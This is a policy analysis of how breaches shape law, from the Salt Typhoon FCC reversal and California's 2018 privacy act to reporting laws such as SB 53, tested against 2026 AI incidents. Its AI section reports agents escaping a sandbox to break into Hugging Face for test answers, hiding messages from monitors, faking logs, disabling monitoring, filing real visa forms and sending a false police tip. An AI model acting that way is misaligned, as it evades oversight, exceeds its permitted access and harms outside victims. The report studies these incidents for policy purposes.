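In September 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into American phone networks. The group breached at least eight companies, and its targets included Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Less than four months later, on 15 January 2025, the FCC issued a ruling, effective at once, that a 1994 wiretapping law required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It also proposed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

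On 20 November 2025, after a change of administration and a petition from three industry associations, the Commission rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules, which had never taken effect. In the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the new majority argued that the 1994 law covers only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", where it routes calls, and so could not support a duty to protect the whole network. It also concluded that the agency could not enforce the law without first making rules.

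The first argument is somewhat persuasive because the words are in the statute. It does less to explain why the majority also dropped the proposed rules, which relied on several other laws as well. On those rules, the majority mostly preferred voluntary cooperation, citing the carriers' promises to patch equipment faster and share more information. Gomez (2025) replied in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that the agency could have fixed any legal fault through an ordinary public consultation. She had proposed one, but her colleagues declined.

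The FCC still issues some security rules. In June 2026 it required basic protections such as strong passwords and firewalls for the country's emergency alert systems, and updated its rules for undersea cables, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). But the alert rules address a different problem, hijacked warnings. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to have government and industry write voluntary practices for phone companies within 18 months of its passage. Some officials think public apathy has slowed the push for binding rules, according to Starks's *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (2026).

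California's legislators passed a notification law within months of receiving breach letters themselves, which suggests that powerful victims help get laws passed. But they don't guarantee lasting regulation. Salt Typhoon's targets included a future president, and his appointees to the FCC still led the reversal.

### Laws that no breach set off

The European Commission began reviewing its 1995 data protection rules in 2009 and proposed the GDPR in January 2012. It argued that the old rules were outdated and that member states applied them differently. By 2012 it could also cite large breaches, including the 2011 theft of details from 77 million PlayStation accounts, but the review had begun before that theft.

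Edward Snowden's disclosures did shape part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Before publishing its proposal, the Commission had dropped a limit on handing Europeans' data to foreign authorities. The European Parliament restored the limit after Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013, and a version of it survives in the final text. The elixir deaths in 1937 also changed a clause in a law that was already in progress.

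No single security incident prompted the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, after a promise by its incoming president in 2019 and a policy paper in 2020. The Commission wanted to protect safety and fundamental rights and to prevent differing national laws. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 influenced the text more than any breach did, because it led legislators to add much fuller duties for general-purpose models.

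Laws also spread by imitation. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran argue in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (2021) that California's privacy act, more than the GDPR, drove the wave of privacy bills in other American states. Virginia passed its act in March 2021 with no scandal in the state to explain it. Matching each state's law with the latest breach would therefore attribute to the breach what was largely a response to other laws.

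### California's 2018 privacy act

California's own act is harder to place in the table. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, began researching a privacy law in January 2016. California lets citizens put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative* dates his first filing to 1 September 2017, six days before Equifax disclosed its breach and more than six months before the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

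Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app that about 270,000 people installed and that also collected data about their friends. The story became a scandal in March 2018. Facebook had already given $200,000 to the campaign against Mactaggart's initiative, and on 11 April it said it would give no more. Robert Hertzberg, a state senator who helped negotiate the law, told CIO Dive that tens of millions of dollars from the technology companies would have had a "chilling effect". The opposition raised $2.15 million, less than Mactaggart spent of his own money.

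The scandal probably made the initiative more likely to win, but the initiative did not need the scandal to get on the ballot, since the campaign had already collected a quarter of the required signatures by early February. In May the campaign filed about 625,000 signatures, and 365,880 were required.

State law let Mactaggart withdraw the measure until 28 June, which set the legislature's timetable. Legislators had reason to bargain because they cannot easily amend a law that voters have passed. They replaced the contents of AB 375, a stalled privacy bill about internet providers, much as Senators had rewritten bills after the Teale breach. Both houses passed it unanimously on the last day, and Governor Brown signed it within hours. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) names Cambridge Analytica in its findings, but the act would take effect only if Mactaggart withdrew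 his initiative.

The law came about 100 days after the scandal but two and a half years after Mactaggart began his research. The initiative supplied most of the law's text and set its date, while the scandal weakened the opposition.

The Equifax breach may also have influenced the law. The initiative would have let consumers sue over any violation, but legislators limited that right mainly to data breaches. Mactaggart (2019), in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*, told a Senate committee that careless handling of stolen data had "enraged" Californians more than any other privacy problem he had looked at. CALPIRG, a consumer group, credited both Equifax and Cambridge Analytica with raising public awareness. Mactaggart and CALPIRG had both campaigned on the subject, so their accounts are weak evidence for the effect of one breach, though they fit the legislators' decision to keep the right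 to sue over breaches.

### Counting the largest breaches

A fairer test selects breaches without regard to what followed. Published rankings are a rough guide because they mix different measures. CSO Online, for example, ranks breaches by users, records or accounts. The list below covers the ten largest data thefts from American companies made public between 2005 and 2022, by number of accounts or customers. It excludes databases left open by mistake and profiles copied from public pages. A breach counts as productive if, within two years, a legislature or regulator adopted a general rule whose sponsors publicly cited that breach.

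| Breach | Made public | Accounts or customers | Rule within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2013 theft | December 2016 | 3 billion | None known |
| Yahoo, 2014 theft | September 2016 | 500 million | None known |
| Marriott | November 2018 | Up to 500 million | California added passport numbers to its notification law |
| FriendFinder | November 2016 | 412 million | None known |
| MySpace | May 2016 | 360 million | None known |
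| Zynga | September 2019 | 173 million | None known |
| LinkedIn | May 2016 | 165 million | None known |
| Dubsmash | February 2019 | 162 million | None known |
| Adobe | October 2013 | 153 million | None known |
| Under Armour | March 2018 | 150 million | None known |

One of the ten breaches led to a law. The thieves who broke into Marriott's reservation system took passport numbers, which California's list of personal information did not include. The state's attorney general and a legislator proposed adding them, citing the breach, and the governor signed the bill in October 2019. Equifax narrowly misses the list of ten, and including it would make the count two out of eleven.

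The result depends heavily on the test used to link laws to breaches. For every breach in the table, at least one state amended its notification law within two years, so a count that ignored sponsors' reasons would link all ten breaches to a law. California extended its law to usernames and passwords less than a week before Adobe disclosed its breach, but the change took effect three months afterwards, so a study that dated laws from when they took effect would wrongly attribute the change to that breach.

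With only ten cases, one success would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 45 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample. They are also not independent, since two involve Yahoo, and five, including both Yahoo thefts, became public between May and December 2016. A full search of 50 states' legislative records might find other sponsors who cited these breaches. The two-year limit excludes slow responses such as Britain's device law. The count has no comparison group of periods without such breaches, so it cannot show whether a breach raises the chance of a law.

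The table gives good reason to doubt that the size of a breach predicts legislation. Most of the thefts involved email addresses and passwords, which people can change, and few victims could point to a loss. The Teale and ChoicePoint breaches together affected fewer than half a million people but led to far more legislation. Research on natural disasters has found something similar. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years and found that neither the number of disasters nor their severity was generally associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. Floods and data breaches differ in many ways, but in both cases the amount of harm seems to predict policy changes less well than people expect.

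### What the productive incidents had in common

The incidents that led to rules usually exposed a gap that legislators could close with a small change to the law. After the Teale breach, California had to require notice to the people affected. After Marriott, it had to add passport numbers to the data its breach law covered, and after Optus, Australia mostly had to raise its maximum privacy penalties. After Equifax, Congress made credit freezes free but did not take up the costly question of security standards.

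Regulation also required someone who could act despite opposition. The TSA had a clear emergency power over pipelines, and its order survived, whereas the FCC relied on a disputed reading of a wiretapping law. In 2018, California's companies faced a ballot measure they liked less than the privacy bill. Federal breach bills had no such pressure behind them, because state laws stayed in place whenever Congress failed to pass one.

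Having legal text ready to adopt was clearly not enough to produce a law, though it seemed to shorten the lags measured earlier. Feinstein had such a text for years, and so did the sponsors of the failed mobile privacy bills. Ready texts seem to have helped mainly where one legislature or agency could adopt them without first settling a larger dispute.

These features come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are hypotheses, and there are exceptions. For example, Mirai led to device security laws that required manufacturers to change their products, although no finished bill was ready when it happened.

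## What have the AI incidents of 2026 set off so far?

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, without anyone telling them to. Within five months of the best-known case becoming public, regulators had opened investigations in the United States and Europe, California had sued OpenAI, and US federal agencies had published voluntary guidelines. No legislature seems to have passed a law written in response. California already required AI developers to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident was so narrow that none of these cases clearly met it.

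### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out a serious breach of its systems from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released.

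OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems. Its researchers turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's later complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. The harm was therefore small, as in the Teale payroll breach.

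OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to their findings, as summarised in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) on the news site Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another, which about 1,200 of them found, and had faked parts of their own activity logs.

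OpenAI gave the researchers investigating the incident only 18 days of activity to examine, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The best independent account of the incident therefore can't show whether OpenAI could have stopped it earlier.

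Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. If it had missed the agents, no American law would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about them.

### What other organisations learned, and when

On 30 July Anthropic began disclosing break-ins by its own Claude models, and by 9 September it had described four, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar case. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

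The Medicare case involved the longest known delay in telling a victim. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had known for about a month by then, and it told the government by writing to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

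In October Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

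| Incident | Who found or disclosed it | When those affected learned of it | Duty to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | It detected the breach itself and disclosed it on 16 July | Not triggered in California; disputed in the EU |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | September, about a month after OpenAI found out | None that clearly applied |
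| Claude's break-ins during security tests | Anthropic | Public disclosures from 30 July to 9 September | None that clearly applied |
| Claude's visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | Anthropic told the government itself and the public in October | None that clearly applied |
| Claude's false police tip, July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October | None that clearly applied |

Older laws did not cover these incidents. Breach notification laws require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it may not know that anyone has broken in, and the laws do not require the owner of an intruding AI agent to warn the victim. Fischer and Presta also report that most of the known attacks exposed no personal data. The SEC's disclosure rule did not apply because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a listed company when its agents misbehaved.

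Criminal law is a poor fit too. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without permission, and here no person intended to. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, suggest that prosecutors could instead argue under fraud, securities and computer crime statutes that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. No prosecutor is known to have tried this over the 2026 incidents.

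### Why California's reporting law did not apply

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours and take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws use the same definition, which covers four kinds of incident:

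- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways that include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
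- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Loss of control fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face, but it counts only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. The same requirement rules out theft of weights, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. That leaves deception, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they found each element of it uncertain. They thought OpenAI probably could not use the test as an excuse, because it was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke deceit. But nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

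The METR and Redwood report strengthened the case that the agents were deceptive, since agents that fake their own logs deceive whoever reads them. But a reportable incident must also involve a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and was far removed from mass injury.

On 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. This limit is reasonable, because an agency that received every minor security report from AI companies might miss the important ones.

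The narrow definition fits badly with the law's purpose, though. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law was meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators could write better rules later. It produced none in the Hugging Face case, where the public evidence came from the victim and from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, so the definition depends on information that a report is supposed to provide. Even if an incident met the definition, the report would need little more than the date and a short summary.

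The legislature had deliberately chosen a light approach. Newsom set up a group of experts after vetoing a stricter bill, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener rewrote his bill, SB 53, to follow their recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California Assembly committee that year described the bill as narrower than its predecessor. At that stage it defined catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, so the final figure of 50 widened the trigger. California's first breach notification law had also started with a narrow trigger.

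### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Newsom vetoed the predecessor, Wiener's SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required the largest developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, to be able to shut the models down, and to hire outside auditors every year. Eight California members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject the bill, calling the dangers "hypothetical".

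Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because there were several ways to trigger the bill. The bill's text partly supports him. It would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. A model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, could qualify even if nobody was hurt and the model had deceived no one. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. Officials could have argued that the Hugging Face breach did not meet that condition, much as they argued that it did not qualify under SB 53.

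Wiener's claim is therefore plausible but not certain. He was also running for Congress when he made it, and had an interest in being proved right.

The governor's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which Newsom had signed and which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That defends the choice to start small but not the result, because the legislature had not updated the law when its session ended on 31 August. The office did not dispute that SB 53 had missed the incident.

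Supporters of SB 1047 argue more broadly that it would have prevented such incidents. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said it would have led to mandatory audits and duties to guard against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. The audits might have made a difference, but OpenAI had already noticed irregular behaviour in May. An auditor would have helped only by interpreting that warning differently or by making it harder for the company to carry on.

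Part of SB 1047 has since become law in Illinois. The state's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to a July briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the bill that month, but its reporting definition was the one California had already adopted, so the incident did not shape it.

### Responses by date

The table counts days from 16 July, when Hugging Face made the breach public. Its last column lists the law or text each response built on.

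| Date in 2026 | Day | Response | Binding on AI developers? | What existed before July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 25 | California Assembly hearing | No | SB 53 |
| 21 August | 36 | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 | No | SB 53 |
| 9 September | 55 | Newsom signs SB 813, on outside safety assessments | It mainly sets up a framework for assessors | The bill, introduced in 2025 |
| 18 September | 64 | Newsom orders agencies to prepare AI safety plans | No, it binds state agencies | Parts of SB 1047 |
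| 29 September | 75 | AI companies sign a White House accord | No | Earlier voluntary pledges |
| 9 October | 85 | White House task force demands immediate disclosure | No clear legal basis | Nothing specific to AI incidents |
| By 14 October | 90 | EU AI Office investigates OpenAI | Yes | The AI Act |
| Mid-October | About 90 | Three federal agencies publish incident practices | No | General guidance on security incidents |
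| Mid-October | About 90 | FTC confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Consumer protection law |
| 16 November | 123 | California sues OpenAI | Only if a court orders changes | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |
| 7 December | 144 | California senators introduce AI bills | Only if they pass | Parts of SB 1047 |

Every response that could compel a developer to act relied on a law already in force before July. The new texts that officials have written because of these incidents are so far all voluntary or unfinished.

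### Enforcement under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in early September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

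Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to his complaint, the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had told the public about only 27 cases. If a court accepts those figures, they are the best evidence so far that voluntary disclosure leaves out most incidents. However, the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and OpenAI has not yet had to respond to the figures in court.

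The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, though it might count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and these demands matter more.

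OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company pointed to its detailed reports on the incident, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. The complaint uses some of this openness against OpenAI, citing its October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Developers watching the case may conclude that it is safer to publish less.

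Other state attorneys general have asked for information without suing over the hack. A group of 15 states wants OpenAI to account for the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The FTC is also using powers it already had. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had begun its investigation over the summer. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The FTC can act if a company misrepresents how safe its systems are or conceals known dangers, and it used the same kind of authority against HTC in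 2013.

### OpenAI's notice to the European Union

The European Union had a more specific law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The AI Office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation, which was public by 14 October.

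It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face did not clearly suffer any of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. OpenAI may have thought it wiser to report than to dispute the definition with a regulator that was due to gain the power to enforce these duties on 2 August.

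The AI Act's definition is therefore open to some of the same objections as California's, but under it the AI Office received a notice and could ask for more information when it found the notice inadequate. California's emergency services office concluded that it was owed no report, and the state began to obtain evidence only when its attorney general opened a separate investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out a gap in the EU rules, which do not require an independent investigation or oblige a developer to share what it learned with other companies.

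### Federal demands and voluntary practices

In late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits. The White House then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October, as news of Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip spread, the task force told AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly.

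No federal statute clearly requires the demanded disclosure, but companies still have reason to comply because the government buys their products and can create other problems for them. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but it does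 not count if an outsider caused it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

This definition would cover much more than SB 53's, because it doesn't depend on whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk of catastrophe rose. The intrusions into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would both count, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look like a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The irregular behaviour that OpenAI noticed in May might have qualified as a near-miss.

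Under the practices, which are not legally binding, developers should keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The practices also set up channels for sharing reports with the three agencies.

Hoefer warns that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbour" arrangements to protect companies that report early and honestly. The federal AI practices cannot offer protection like CIRCIA's, because only a statute can bind courts and other regulators.

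### OpenAI's request and the bills that followed

OpenAI had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

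That wording would cover Hugging Face, and perhaps the Medicare portal, depending on what the agent reached there. It would not cover the visa applications or the false police tip, since neither involved breaking through anyone's security. GovAI's proposals go further by adding near-misses, covering models used only inside a company, and requiring independent investigations of serious enough cases. OpenAI's support still matters because it removes one of the law's main opponents, although a company may prefer a narrow duty it helped to write.

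The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and SB 53 was not changed. Newsom signed a different bill, SB 813, on 9 September. The California Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026) describes it as the first American framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in early 2025, long before the breach, so the breach cannot have inspired it, though it may have made the bill easier to sign.

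Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) connects the order to alarm over the rogue AI incidents and describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The link between the incidents and the response is fairly clear here, but the order cannot impose duties on developers.

The Assembly held another hearing on SB 53 on 27 October. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a comprehensive package of bills once the legislature returned. In August she had said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Anthropic had meanwhile written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe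 risks, a stronger power than any in the existing law.

The new session opened on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. SB 1047 had included a duty to be able to shut models down.

The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) gives the fullest account. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require monthly reports on how developers use their computing power. It would also let the Office of Emergency Services limit research or delay a developer's internal use of a new model if the office found that AI was advancing too fast to control. McNerney proposed the moratorium and a measure requiring continuous oversight by outside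 evaluators set up under an earlier bill, probably SB 813. Bonta backed Becker's bill as a way to address the problems that led to his lawsuit.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a missing duty to report, but these proposals go well beyond adding one. The senators are responding to the breach, but at least as much to the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors, a concern that developers such as Anthropic had raised. A bill that only widened SB 53's definition would require less of companies, and OpenAI has already endorsed a version of that change.

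Congress has not got much further. One bill, meant to catch problems early, would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators are also considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm. The proposed board to review cyber and AI incidents is pending too.

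The Australian government was planning tougher rules for AI companies by November, according to Information Age. It has an unusually direct reason to act because, like California's legislators in 2002, it was a victim of a breach and learned of it late.

None of these proposals will be in force when the RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect. Unless legislators act before 1 January 2027, three American states will from that date apply a definition that no known AI break-in has clearly met.

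## Which earlier patterns forecast the timing and form of AI rules?

Six patterns recur in the older cases, and two of them have one part that holds up and one that doesn't. In the table, "strong" means the pattern held in most of the older cases and would have led a forecaster to the right answer in 2026. "Weak" means the older cases are mixed or events in 2026 have not yet tested the pattern. Even the strong patterns rest on a few dozen older cases and five months of AI incidents.

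| Pattern | Does 2026 fit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bills written before an incident pass before new ones | Yes | Strong |
| Having a bill ready makes a law likely | No | Unsupported |
| Lawmakers require disclosure before they require security | Yes in American states, no in the EU | Strong for the states |
| The first reporting trigger is too narrow | Yes | Strong |
| Lawmakers soon widen it | Not so far | Weak |
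| American states lead while Congress stalls | Yes | Strong |
| Executive action takes weeks, and statutes take months or years | Partly | Weak |
| Rules borrowed from older laws keep their old triggers | Yes | Strong |

### Bills that were already waiting

Among the older statutes and amendments, those with an existing text to copy took a median of 124 days, compared with 582 days for the rest. The first new AI laws should therefore be ones that someone drafted before July 2026. SB 813, California's law on outside safety assessments, fits this pattern. Its sponsor introduced it in early 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it 55 days after the Hugging Face breach became public. Everything officials wrote in response to the breach is still voluntary or pending.

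Part of this is expected, since a bill that is already written can pass sooner than one that still has to be drafted. California's session also ended six weeks after the breach became public. Legislators could have replaced the contents of a bill already in progress, as Peace and Simitian did after the Teale breach in 2002, but they did not do so for SB 53 even after OpenAI asked for changes.

Pending bills can help forecasters predict the wording of a law, but they are a poor guide to whether one will pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and undergo outside audits, so Congress had a relevant bill available during an alarming summer. Senator Feinstein's breach notification bills stalled in the same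 way.

### Disclosure before security

By 2018 every American state required companies to report breaches, but only 16 had breach laws that also required reasonable security. AI law in the states has started the same way. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties and liability, and then signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom had requested, had recommended starting with disclosure, arguing that public information about AI systems would help later policymakers decide what else to require.

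*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, describes the problem the law was meant to ease, which is that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure rules are a compromise because a legislature can write them without first agreeing on what a safe system looks like, as was also true of breach notification in 2002.

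The next AI rules may resemble what OpenAI requested in August. Constantin reports that the company asked for wider reporting and stronger cybersecurity protections throughout model development. Illinois has already gone beyond disclosure by requiring annual audits starting in 2028.

The European Union did not follow this order. A single law, the AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Governments elsewhere have mostly preferred to monitor developments. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer. They found that just 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that only the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to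 evaluate their models.

### A narrow trigger, and how long it stays narrow

Amendments to California's first breach notification law narrowed its definition of personal information in the bill's final weeks. SB 53 was also weakened by amendments in 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, they limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. These amendments probably explain why officials could treat the Hugging Face intrusion, in which nobody was hurt, as outside the law.

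Other states then copied the result. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a high threshold for reportable incidents: 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the final version uses California's definition instead. New York's law therefore has the same gap as California's.

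Predicting when a state will close such a gap is much harder. California took about five years to add medical information to its notification law. By 2018, only 12 of the 45 states whose laws began without a deadline had added one. California may amend SB 53 sooner because OpenAI has already endorsed a wider trigger and the state's attorney general wants tougher rules, but the first chance to do so went by in August.

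The first addition will probably be intrusions into other organisations' systems, since OpenAI has proposed wording for that. Near-misses will be harder to add, as will a rule for counting many small failures together. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that SB 53 lacks such a rule, and they found the same gap across the jurisdictions they mapped. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times, and a law that assesses each event separately might not require a report on any of those incidents.

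### States, Congress and the executive

Congress has failed to pass a general breach notification law since 2003, while every state has passed one. The three reporting laws aimed at frontier AI developers are also all state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom offering the law as a model for other states while there is no comprehensive federal law.

However, Congress may find it easier to override state AI laws than state breach notification laws. Only three states have laws like SB 53, whereas more than 40 had notification laws by the time the House passed Representative Rush's bill. Each new state law adds protections for Congress to argue over, so an override will probably get harder with time.

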